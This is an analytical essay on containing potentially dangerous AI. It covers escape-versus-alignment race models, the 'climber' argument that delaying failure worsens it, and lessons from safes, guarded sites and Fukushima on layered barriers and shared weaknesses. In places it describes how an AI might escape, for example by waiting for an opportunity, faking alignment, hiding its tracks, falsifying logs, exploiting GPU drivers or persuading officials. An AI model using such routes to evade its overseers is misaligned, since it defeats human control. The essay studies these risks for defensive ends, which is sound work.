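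We have reasons to think M is above zero. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, an older forum post, argues that the first general AIs will probably be too weak to improve themselves explosively, and that containment can make them safe enough to experiment on. For example, researchers could stage temptations to catch malicious behavior, or check how well they can monitor the AI's reasoning. The argument is plausible for weak systems, but it is less informative about M for a superintelligence, which may recognize the same experiments as tests.

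M is also unlikely to be constant. Bostrom (2026) assumes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that safety research advances at a moderate pace until the real system exists, then speeds up sharply because researchers can test it. The fastest progress lasts weeks or months, and fairly fast progress continues for about a year. After several slower years, only slow fundamental research is left. These phases are assumptions, though sensible ones, and they strengthen the case for a box that holds only briefly. If M is 0.5 for the first year and 0.05 after that, and the hazard doubles every four months, alignment has about a 39% chance of coming first, compared with 14% when M is a steady 0.1. Nearly all of that 39% comes from the first year, while the box is still fairly sound.

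Nobody knows the true rates, and using the average of each gives the wrong answer. If M is 0.1 and L is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the chance that alignment comes first is about 63%, although the average L of 0.1 would give 50%. Uncertainty about M lowers the chance instead. If L is 0.1 and M is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the chance drops to 33%, because in half of the cases extra time doesn't help. Someone who suspects that alignment research may never succeed should therefore value a box less than the average rate suggests.

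Experience can reduce uncertainty about L. In the example with two possible hazards, ten years without an unrecovered escape would raise the probability that the box is the good one from 50% to 86%, and the expected hazard would fall from 0.1 to about 0.036. But this holds only if a bad box would probably have failed by then, which may not be true if the AI is waiting for a better opportunity to escape.

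### When to open the box

In the race, alignment arrives all at once, and the AI can then leave its box safely. More realistically, the risk of releasing it falls gradually, and someone must decide when that risk is low enough. Published models of AI timing are mostly about this decision, and they assume that a superintelligence is launched by choice rather than escaping. Many of them use Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out clearly. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, adds up for as long as people are exposed to it, while a step risk comes with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Holding a dangerous AI in a box is a state risk, and releasing it is a step risk.

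*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of release. The chance that all goes well is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the release then succeeds. Waiting improves the overall odds as long as the proportional growth rate of the release's chance of success exceeds the background hazard h, the rate at which the chance of survival falls. If the release risk falls at a steady proportional rate d, the best time to release is when that risk reaches h/(h + d). With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a release risk that falls by 10% a year, that threshold is about 1%.

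In the model, h is the risk from other threats to humanity, but it can instead stand for the risk from a leaky box. If the release risk still falls by 10% a year, the model's rule can be applied to the three boxes in the table. Under that rule, people release the AI once the release risk is down to 33% if L is 0.05, 50% if L is 0.1, and 67% if L is 0.2. A worse box means accepting a higher release risk, because each year spent waiting for a safer release is more dangerous.

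These odds are terrible, and they depend on there being only two options. The model implies that people should eventually deploy the system, however dangerous it is, as long as the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero. That may make sense when the hazard comes from asteroids, which nobody can switch off. But the operators of a boxed AI may be able to shut it down, which would end the hazard from that system, though not from others.

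Bostrom reaches a related result from different values. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and the main harm he sees in waiting is that they keep dying of ordinary causes. When safety progress is very slow, waiting gains little, so most of his cases favor an early launch. The exception is when the initial risk is very high and there is almost no progress, in which case it is best never to launch. For containment, slow progress is a good reason to ask whether to keep running the AI at all, but a poor reason to let it out unless one shares his view of how much harm delay does.

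### Several projects and a limited lead

The model also assumes there is only one box. If three projects each run a dangerous AI with L at 0.1, and an unrecovered escape from any of them is a catastrophe for everyone, the hazards add up to 0.3. With M at 0.1, alignment has a 25% chance of coming first. That chance rises to 29% if one project halves its hazard, and to 40% if all three do.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds a similar pattern for the speed of development. Each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In his scenario, three racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common limit on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. When only one lab slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and much of the benefit is lost.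 The pattern arises because a careful project is still exposed to the danger from careless ones. That reason doesn't depend heavily on his assumptions, though the percentages do.

Rivals also limit how long any project can keep its AI confined. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need and how much time they would allow for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, the US government one to three years, and a leading company acting alone two to nine months.

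Suppose alignment has to arrive before the lead runs out and before any escape. With M and L both at 0.1, the chance of success is 43% for a lead of ten years, 23% for three years and 7% for nine months. Halving L raises the ten-year figure to 52%, but the nine-month figure stays at about 7% because the box was likely to last nine months anyway. Doubling M instead raises the nine-month figure to 13%.

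## The argument that delay makes the eventual failure worse

In the race model, every unrecovered escape is equally bad, whenever it happens. But if AI systems grow more powerful while their containers hold, a late escape may do much more harm than an early one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use this point to argue that, under certain assumptions, safety measures that delay failure are dangerous. Their conclusion goes further than the uncontainability objection, according to which such measures are only worthless.

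### The climber and the chalk

A rock climber is four feet above the ground on a climb you are certain she can't finish, and she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her get higher but wouldn't prevent her fall. A fall from where she is now would break a few bones, while one from higher up could kill her. So it would be wrong to give her the chalk, even though it is a safety device.

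Cappelen and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. A system is becoming more powerful, it will fail at some point, and a safety measure would postpone the failure until the system is even more powerful. They define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they think some other definitions would also work.

The argument doesn't need certainty about how bad each fall would be. There might be spikes and pillows on the ground, so that some low falls do more damage than some high ones. You should still refuse the chalk if high falls are worse on average. The AI version has four premises:

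1. Certain failure: we are sure that a safety failure will occur.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety than if we don't.
4. Common decency: if we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant must decide which premise to reject. They apply the argument only to safety measures that let the danger grow. Locking your front door, for example, is excluded because it doesn't help to develop more dangerous burglars.

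### The replies they consider

Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into optimism, mitigation and holism.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. It isn't enough for them to say that safety measures will make disasters rarer, because rarer disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, and on this argument a longer wait makes it worse. They have to claim that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt:

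- Bottlenecking: every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or a physical switch, and this limits how reliable it can get.
- The perfection barrier: safety becomes disproportionately harder as it nears perfection. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Doing damage needs no such aim.
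- Equilibrium fluctuation: powerful AI could also help to improve safety, but even if safety kept pace on average, danger would sometimes get ahead. The later this first happens, the more powerful the AI is and the worse the disaster.

Mitigators accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber who will eventually fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply with the same three points. The people and switches that limit damage are as fallible as the ones that prevent it. Undoing harm takes finer control than causing it, just as stilling the ripples in a pond is harder than throwing in the rock. Mitigation also tends to change when failures happen, and if it delays them, it can make them worse, as chalk does when it helps a climber get higher before she falls.

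Holists look beyond the first failure. Some think that AI will do enough good to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a horrific virus. Other holists think that a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues respond that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This response works only if the climbs are alike, but holists claim that a fall changes how people climb afterwards, or whether they climb again. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues call it "somewhat naive" to hope that one serious failure would end all climbing, but admit that they have no conclusive argument against it.

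They classify holism as an objection to the comparison premise, but it seems to fit the getting-worse premise better. A holist can agree that safety makes the AI more powerful at the first failure and still deny that the world turns out worse overall.

### Containment as chalk or as handles

Cappelen and colleagues list containment among the mitigation strategies and cite the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues. That classification is only partly right, since a container also delays escapes. Containment fits better under an exception they allow near the end of the paper, in which someone fixes easy-to-grab handles to the rock a climber is scaling. The handles make a fall less likely, and if she does fall, she can grab one to slow herself down. She gets higher, but the expected impact may still be smaller, so they grant that "climbing with handles could be a great idea".

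If a container has several barriers and good alarms, its operators may be able to stop an escape partway. The damage then depends on what the AI can reach as well as on how capable it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about AI risk in general. It argues that superhuman ability alone does not establish existential danger, that limits on access and execution can reduce risk while keeping a system useful, and that greater capability may even strengthen safeguards. However, multiple barriers help only with escapes that people can still reverse. If the AI becomes strong enough to defeat every barrier at once, they will not slow its escape.

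The comparison premise also assumes that the AI keeps gaining power while it is contained, as the climber keeps gaining height. But a container doesn't make an AI more powerful, and its developers could hold the system at its present level while they study it. One reader made a related objection on a forum page that carries the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues, writing that the climbing example is a very poor match for the main safety measure people argue for, which is pausing or halting development. Another asked whether the argument just assumes its conclusion. That is a little harsh, but there isn't much left to prove once someone grants that safety measures raise the AI's power at its first failure and that this makes the world worse.

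Containment does make the eventual failure worse if it encourages developers to go further than they otherwise would. Cappelen and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which an AI that seems safe attracts more funding and the funding speeds up work on a dangerous one. This is a plausible worry about any container that works well. How much it matters depends on what developers would do without the container. A third reader on the forum page, who agreed with the argument, said that people seem to be rushing ahead even though they know of no promising alignment methods. If that is right, withholding containment would do little to stop them.

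### When delay breaks even

The certain-failure premise leaves no chance that alignment comes first. Suppose instead that containment gives alignment a chance p of arriving in time and preventing the failure. Without containment, an early failure is certain and does damage E. With it, a later failure does damage F, unless alignment comes first. Delay is then better when

(1 − p)F < E

If p is 10%, the later failure must be less than about 1.1 times as bad as the early one. The limit rises to 2 times if p is 50% and 10 times if p is 90%. The three boxes compared in the race model gave alignment a 33%, 50% or 67% chance, so their limits are 1.5, 2 and 3 times.

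These limits are tight if AI is improving quickly. To see how quickly is too quickly, let the damage grow at a steady rate g while the box holds. As in the race model, alignment arrives at rate M and unrecovered escapes happen at rate L. As long as g is less than M + L, the expected damage with containment is

E × L / (M + L − g)

This is less than E exactly when g is less than M, so containment is better than immediate failure only if alignment arrives at a faster rate than the damage grows. This condition doesn't depend on the quality of the box. Over a short wait, the chance of avoiding the failure is M times the length of the wait, and the damage grows by a fraction equal to g times that length, so waiting helps only if M is larger than g.

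The quality of the box does affect how much people gain or lose. M is again 0.1 a year. If damage grows by 5% a year, a box with L at 0.2 reduces expected damage to 0.8E, and a tighter one with L at 0.05 reduces it to 0.5E. If damage grows by 12% a year, the same two boxes raise it to about 1.1E and 1.7E, so the tighter box is the worse choice, as in the climber argument. If damage doubled every four months, containment would be better than immediate failure only if alignment took less than six months on average.

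Damage can't keep doubling for long, though. A climber who is already high enough to die from a fall is in no more danger ten feet higher. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the height at which a fall might be fatal. They doubt that damage from AI has a maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people forever instead of killing them. That would be worse than extinction, but an AI that can kill everyone could probably enslave them too, so it isn't clear that more power would make this outcome more likely.

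If a superintelligence can already do as much harm as it ever could, E and F are equal, and any chance that alignment is solved before containment fails makes delay worthwhile. The climber argument is therefore weak in the case that most worries proponents of containment. It is a better argument against containing weaker systems while their developers build stronger ones.

A maximum on damage also weakens Cappelen and colleagues' argument that mitigation can do harm even if it leaves the average date of failure unchanged, because it may spread out the possible dates. Suppose damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure after two years or eight does 34 on average. But if damage can't exceed 30 units, the average for the spread-out dates falls to 17, so spreading them out reduces the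 average damage.

### When the first failure is not the last

Like the climber argument, the calculation so far assumes that no later failures follow an early one. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a case where later disasters do follow. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is obviously right. They answer that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain. Losing the village might, for example, lead the town to improve its security.

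This possibility can go into the calculation too. Let q be the chance that people avert the later failure after they have suffered the early one. Without containment, the expected damage is now E + (1 − q)F, and delay is better when

(q − p)F < E

If q is no larger than p, containment is the better choice however bad the later failure would be. If the early failure is certain to prevent the later one, q is 1 and the condition is the same as before. The climber argument is strongest in this case, because a small disaster would replace a large one.

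If the later failure would be extinction, the choice between a small early disaster and a period of containment depends almost entirely on which is more likely to prevent it, because the early disaster is so much smaller. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as a disaster that killed 10,000. If that disaster were even one percentage point more likely than containment to prevent extinction, it would save 80 million lives on average, far more than the 10,000 it took.

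### Small failures as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* gives a reason to think a small disaster might be the better protection. It describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers or a worldwide ban could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. If AI does become extremely powerful, it could be aligned, or oversight could let people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who wrote the paper, think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, since an accident can convince governments of the danger and give them something to agree on.

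Preventing an accident may therefore allow a worse one later. In their Crucial Scenario, an AI in 2030 is able to destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and development continues. In 2040 a more powerful AI gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, they suggest, people might have banned the research in time.

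They accept that the size of this drawback is hard to estimate, and that preventing any particular accident may barely change the chance of a ban. Small accidents are likely but not very persuasive, and accidents large enough to persuade everyone are less likely. To be persuasive, an accident must also be clearly caused by the AI and must not look as if a minor change to the system would have prevented it. Even a large number of deaths doesn't always lead to a ban, as with cars, which kill more than a million people a year and remain legal.

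Critics in the same journal questioned whether anyone could use accidents in this way. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that some dangers build up without early accidents. For decades, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. They could borrow from each other when they ran short, so no failure prompted stricter rules before the system reached a tipping point. She also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who weakens safety rules in the hope of a useful accident treats the accident's victims as a mere means to help other people.

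Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne address the moral worry in their response to another commentary, in which Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents are a feasible route to a ban. They say they support neither causing accidents nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They propose working hard for a ban once an accident has happened. This position is much more modest than the Crucial Scenario suggests, and it gives nobody a reason to leave an AI uncontained.

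Containment can also produce warnings, because an escape that the operators catch in time reveals a flaw without killing anyone. *AI Survival Stories* allows that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. It seems sensible to let weak systems, in particular, fail early and often inside a container. Developers then learn much of what they would from an uncontained early failure, at a small fraction of E.

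Such warnings are probably more useful for improving designs than for changing policy. A breach that operators catch within an hour looks like proof that the safeguards work, and a flaw they fix the next day looks like a problem that needs only a minor change. If the operators keep a failure to themselves, no one else can learn from it. The worry behind the Crucial Scenario therefore applies when operators hide containment failures, and the remedy is to publish them.

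### A standard set for thousands of years

Oversight is the closest of the four survival stories to containment. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine tools that always reveal when an AI is planning humanity's destruction, such as a lie detector that reads its internal workings, and a shutdown button that always stops the AI. Oversight has to work however capable or misaligned AI becomes, and keep the risk low enough for humanity to survive for many thousands of years. They doubt that it can, again because of bottlenecking, the perfection barrier and equilibrium fluctuation.

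A temporary container doesn't have to meet this standard. If the annual risk of catastrophe is constant, a 90% chance of getting through 3,000 years requires keeping that risk to about 1 in 28,500. For a 90% chance of getting through ten years, about 1 in 95 is enough. A container for a ten-year research program can therefore be about 300 times as risky each year as the oversight story requires and still have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

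They note that their challenges could also apply to shorter periods, and this is partly true, since a tired guard is as likely to make a mistake in the first year as in the thousandth. But the perfection barrier is much weaker over shorter periods because small risks have less time to add up.

Equilibrium fluctuation depends less on elapsed time, because the danger comes from new capabilities that existing safeguards don't cover, and a fast-improving AI could develop many of them in a few years. If each one carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 60% after ten of them and about 5% after sixty, however long that takes. A short period of containment qualifies for the easier standard only if the AI doesn't change too much during it.

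In their model, temporary containment also helps by giving people more time to make alignment succeed. They treat the four stories as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the overall chance of destruction is 6.25%. Oversight is the last layer, for a world in which powerful AI exists and alignment has failed. Without oversight, the chance of destruction would be 12.5%. A container that raised alignment's chance from 50% to 75% would bring it back down to 6.25%, the same reduction that a 50% chance of permanent oversight would achieve.

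This benefit depends on alignment being achievable, and the exchange between Cappelen and colleagues and their critics is mildly encouraging on that question. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc 2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues fail to substantiate the claim that extremely powerful AI will come into destructive conflict with humanity. They reply that they meant only to give reasons for assigning alignment a lower probability, not to prove that it will fail. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne also say in the climber paper that nobody can be completely sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore us. Anyone who grants this much can hardly set p at zero.

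Leonard Dung suggests in a commentary that aligned AIs could restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a fifth survival story. They also agree in principle that their estimate of the risk is an upper bound, though they doubt that it is far too high. They connect Dung's point with scalable oversight, a research program in which each capable, aligned AI helps people test the next, more capable one. If that works, each container has to hold only until people have aligned the system inside it and can use that system to check its successor, rather than for thousands of years.

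They make another argument against oversight, which shortening the period does not answer. They expect researchers to keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems stay safe, and to give up a little control whenever doing so adds a lot of capability. A temporary container would face this pressure from its first day. If developers treat each year without an incident as permission to build a more powerful system, the potential damage can grow faster than alignment research advances, and in that case a better container makes the expected outcome worse.

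## What safes, guarded sites and nuclear plants show about layered barriers

The harm from an escape depends partly on how far the AI gets before somebody stops it. Engineers in several older fields deal with the same problem. They assume their barriers will fail, estimate how long each will last or how often it will fail, and plan how people will respond.

### Safes rated by the minute

Anyone with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so makers don't claim their safes are impossible to open. The main American standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), instead sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for "tool", and the number is how many minutes of "net working time" the safe must resist a tool attack, according to the dealer Safe & Vault Store. Net working time counts only the time testers spend working on the safe.

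A rating also covers only a particular attack. For these two classes, the testers attack the door and the front face. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, they succeed if they open the door or make a hole of six square inches. The rating doesn't measure how long a thief would need to cut through the back. Even at the front, a TL-15 safe offers only "a limited degree of protection" against common hand tools.

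A safe rated to resist a break-in for fifteen minutes is plenty if the police arrive in five, but it is little use if nobody checks the shop until Monday. So a buyer can't judge whether a rating is good enough without knowing about the alarm and the people who answer it.

### Detection, delay and response

In 1999 the security consultant Winn Schwartau expressed this relation as a formula:

P > D + R

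P is protection time, how long the barrier resists an attack. D is detection time, how long the attack goes unnoticed, and R is response time, how long people then take to stop it. In Schwartau's example of a jewelry store with no protection, P is zero and D + R is 121 seconds, so the robbers have about two minutes before anyone stops them. Peer to Peer (2025), a magazine on legal technology, applies the rule to a bank whose alarm takes two minutes to alert the police, who take another five to respond. The vault has to hold for more than seven minutes.

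Quick detection is useful only if someone can respond. In February 2014 a co-pilot hijacked an Ethiopian Airlines flight and landed it in Geneva just after six in the morning. Ground control knew about the hijacking, but no Swiss fighter escorted the plane because the air force did not operate before eight on weekdays.

Where the alarm is placed matters as much as how strong the barriers are. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design manual since replaced by newer editions, describes an intruder who climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks into a building, gets through a hardened inner door and then needs three minutes at the target. The whole attack takes 8 minutes 39 seconds, so guards can stop it if they respond in five minutes but not if they need eleven.

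If each step takes the middle of the time range given in *UFC 4-021-02NF*, the intruder is over the fence after 9 seconds, reaches the building a minute later, gets inside at 2:39 and opens the inner door at 5:39. Suppose the guards respond in five minutes, but the site can afford only one sensor.

| Sensor and barrier | Alarm | Guards arrive | Intruder finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the inner door | 5:39 | 10:39 | 8:39 | Guards 2:00 late |
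| Same sensor, inner door twice as strong | 8:39 | 13:39 | 11:39 | Guards 2:00 late |
| Sensor on the outer door | 2:39 | 7:39 | 8:39 | Guards 1:00 early |
| Sensor on the fence | 0:09 | 5:09 | 8:39 | Guards 3:30 early |

Doubling the strength of the inner door gains nothing, because the alarm goes off only when that door opens. The stronger door delays the guards by as much as it delays the intruder, so P and D in the formula both rise by three minutes. Moving the sensor to the fence gains five and a half minutes without any change to the walls. For this reason, an older US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, counts delay only from the first point of detection. A thicker wall does help if the intruder reaches it after setting off the alarm.

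In the simple rule, cutting a minute from detection time (D) is worth the same as adding a minute to protection time (P). Schwartau also favors working on detection and reaction because it lets defenders rely less on the "unmeasurable protection process". This reason applies especially well to AI. Nobody can test a container against a superintelligence before one exists, but operators can stage a breach and time how long they take to notice it and shut the machine down. These drills will underestimate detection time, though, if the real AI hides its tracks better than the people who staged the breach.

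For a whole container, P is the time from the first breach to irreversible harm, so an escape is unrecovered when D + R is longer than P. The race model assumed a value for the share of escapes that operators don't catch in time, which this rule can be used to estimate. Suppose an AI needs eight hours on average to do irreversible harm after a breach, and this time varies randomly with a constant hazard. If the operators always need two hours to notice and stop the breach, they are too late 22% of the time. If they need only one hour, they are too late 12% of the time. Doubling the AI's average time to sixteen hours, with the operators still needing two, would also lower the share to 12%.

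Human guards may be too slow. An AI might do in seconds what takes a burglar minutes, and the containment failures of 2026 show how long people can take to notice. An automatic tripwire can cut both D and R to a fraction of a second, but only for the kinds of behavior its designers thought to watch for. Babcock and colleagues also warn that developers could ignore or disable tripwires that seem to give false alarms. D and R would then be longer than the system's design suggests.

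### Nuclear plants and the failure of several barriers at once

A reactor's designers can't wait for guards to arrive, so they rely on defense in depth, usually with five levels. First, they try to prevent faults, and second, to detect and control the ones that happen anyway. Third, safety systems keep a serious fault from damaging the fuel. Fourth, if those systems fail, operators try to limit the accident inside the plant. Fifth, if radioactive material gets out, emergency plans protect people nearby.

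Defense in depth is appealing because three mediocre barriers can together be as reliable as one excellent barrier. If each fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or once in 1,000.

Layered barriers are much less reliable if they share a weakness. A common-cause failure is one event or flaw that defeats several barriers at once. Suppose three barriers each fail 10% of the time, and a fifth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. That shared cause then occurs 2% of the time. Each barrier also fails separately 8% of the time, and the chance that all three separate failures coincide is 0.08³, or about 0.05%. The total chance that all three barriers fail is about 2%, roughly 20 times the 0.1% for independent barriers.

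Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so more barriers of the same kind hardly help. A fourth barrier lowers the chance that all of them fail only from 2.05% to 2.00%, and a hundred would still leave it at 2%. Halving the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause, from a fifth to a tenth, lowers that chance to about 1.1%.

Each of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had at least two emergency generators to power its cooling pumps, because reactor fuel gives off heat long after a shutdown. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the generators started, as designed. About fifty minutes later a tsunami some 14 meters high reached the site, whose defenses allowed for less than half that height. The water disabled all but one of the generators, either directly or by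 flooding the equipment that distributed their power. It also disabled many of the batteries. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling and melted down.

If the generators had failed independently, losing so many within minutes would have been almost impossible. But much of the equipment sat in basements close to the sea, so one flood could reach it. The surviving generator, at reactor 6, was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground. Its power kept reactors 5 and 6 safe. Some of the other generators were also air-cooled and stayed dry, but they were useless because their switchgear was under water. So backups that differ in obvious ways can still depend on the same thing.

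### Which weaknesses AI safeguards share

Babcock and colleagues apply defense in depth to AI containers through what they call graceful degradation, which means that a container should lose its protection one layer at a time instead of all at once. In their design, the AI must break each layer before it can start probing the next one out. Intrusion detectors monitor for breaches, ideally from the outer layers, where the AI has more trouble finding and disabling them. The first breach then removes one layer and alerts the operators while the others are still intact.

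Without detection, an AI can break one layer, keep what it has gained and take its time on the next. A tripwire that halts the program takes away this progress, so a failed attempt leaves the AI worse off. The AI could still get through every layer before anyone can react.

Babcock and colleagues' advice on choosing layers is much the same as the lesson from Fukushima. They sort the available tools into physical isolation, programming languages that restrict what code can do, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines and instruction-by-instruction emulation. Tools within a category tend to have similar strengths and limitations, so combining categories is usually more useful than adding a second tool of the same kind. Layers from different categories may still share a weakness lower in the system. Babcock and colleagues single out the drivers for graphics processors, the chips that do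 most of the computing in modern AI. These drivers are very complicated and need low-level access to the hardware, and a flaw in them could let an AI get around several software layers at once.

Shared weaknesses are also a problem for methods that work on the AI's own behavior. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) opens by comparing one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, all of them fail together about once in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, ten times that of the single technique. If a fifth of failures are shared, as assumed earlier, the chance is 2%, which is still twice that of the single technique.

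They then check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. Three of the techniques are cheap to use with current training methods:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the AI's answers
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another AI does the rating
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI

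All three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions. These include AI that becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps, AI that learns early to fake good behavior, and tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process the techniques share.

Other pairs of techniques overlap much less. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a system that only pretends to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think a deceptive AI could fool representation engineering, but that it would withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate. Together, the two techniques would cover nearly every condition on their list. However, nobody knows whether debate works in practice,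 and both techniques depend on the AI carrying over what it learned in training to new situations, as do all but one of the seven techniques.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and parts of it are rough. In their table, they rate iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, as safe from deception, but in their discussion they say it may be vulnerable. Two techniques that share a condition for failure also may not fail together, since both can struggle with very capable AI but fail at different levels of capability. The table therefore doesn't give a figure for the shared fraction, but it makes a very small fraction hard to believe for the three cheap techniques. This matters because a shared fraction of one fifth was already enough to make the result 20 times worse.

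Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and control, but suggest that these are promising additional layers because they work so differently. Containment seems to be such a layer, since a locked-down network connection doesn't depend on whether human raters judged the AI's answers correctly, and it can hold while the AI is pretending to be aligned. But an extreme or sudden rise in capability threatens both the container and most alignment techniques, so it could defeat them together, as the tsunami disabled Fukushima's generators.

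Defense in depth is now fairly standard advice for AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it "may be needed" because every individual safeguard has limits. Its example is a model trained to behave safely, with input filters, output filters and a separate content monitor. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that developers had begun to combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring.

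The 2026 edition describes sandboxing, which keeps an AI agent from directly influencing the outside world, as effective at limiting harm. It adds that developers can't always use it for jobs that require the AI to act there. Other layers also have limits. Human supervisors tend to trust AI systems too much and often can't keep up with them, and monitors that read an AI's written reasoning can become unreliable if developers train the AI against them.

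Most of this layering is meant to stop people from misusing AI, and its layers may also share weaknesses. Attackers have gotten models to give harmful answers by writing requests in Morse code or in languages that are rare in the training data. A filter built from similar data could easily miss the same requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still at a relatively high rate, and that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited.

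It also notes that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". That is far less definite than a safe's fifteen-minute rating, though it may be a reasonable place to begin. Without numbers, nobody can check whether a new layer has made a system ten times safer or only slightly so.

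### Physical limits on a superintelligence

Security engineers normally describe an attacker by what it can do. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that limits of computation, information and physics would bind even a superintelligence, and that people can build safeguards that rely on those limits. They expect the safeguards to "deny, delay, and expose" harmful actions, which gives people time to notice and respond, but they don't expect perfect containment.

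In their illustration, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Alice and Bob add protections as AIvan's assumed abilities grow. When it can find keys stored on a computer, they move the keys offline. They put the equipment inside metal shielding that blocks radio signals, and switch to codes that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and used only once. An intercepted five-letter message could then stand for any five letters with equal probability, so more intelligence or computing power wouldn't help AIvan decode it. AIvan would have to get the key itself, or get the message before Alice encodes it.

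A similar limit could apply to an AI trying to copy itself out of a container. Suppose its files take up a terabyte and the only line out physically can't carry more than a kilobyte a second. A full copy would take about 32 years, which leaves plenty of time to notice. But even if the limit never failed, the AI could use another route: in one second, it could send a short message that persuades somebody to help it.

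Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI's attempts to persuade people may fail or be detected, and that defenders can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action or by splitting a secret among them. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three officials, and their decisions are independent, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading all three. An official who refuses can also raise the alarm. But the officials, like the generators, may share a weakness. The same false emergency might convince all of them, and if they talk to each other, persuading the most senior one may be enough.

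Critics of the RAND report point out that people have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems weren't connected to the internet. Shielding and encryption also fail if someone tricks or bribes an insider. If human attackers can do this, the critics say, we shouldn't expect the same measures to stop a superintelligence.

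Stuxnet is a strong objection to relying on any one safeguard, but a weaker one to buying time. Because the network had no outside connection, Stuxnet's makers had to find another way in, probably on a portable drive. The Iranians' larger problem was detection, because the worm made the readings look normal while it damaged the machines. Protection time (P) was longer than it would have been on an open network, but detection time (D) was longer still. An AI that could falsify its operators' logs would delay detection in the same way.

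The critics also argue that the RAND approach presumes slow progress. Its safeguards need repeated, thorough reassessment, which could take years, and a fast-improving AI might not leave that much time. This objection seems right and is harder to answer. The safeguards are meant to protect the systems an AI might attack, so they could work even against an uncontained AI. But defenders would have to install them at power plants, laboratories and weapons sites around the world, and any neglected site would remain open to attack. A single container is much quicker to inspect and update.

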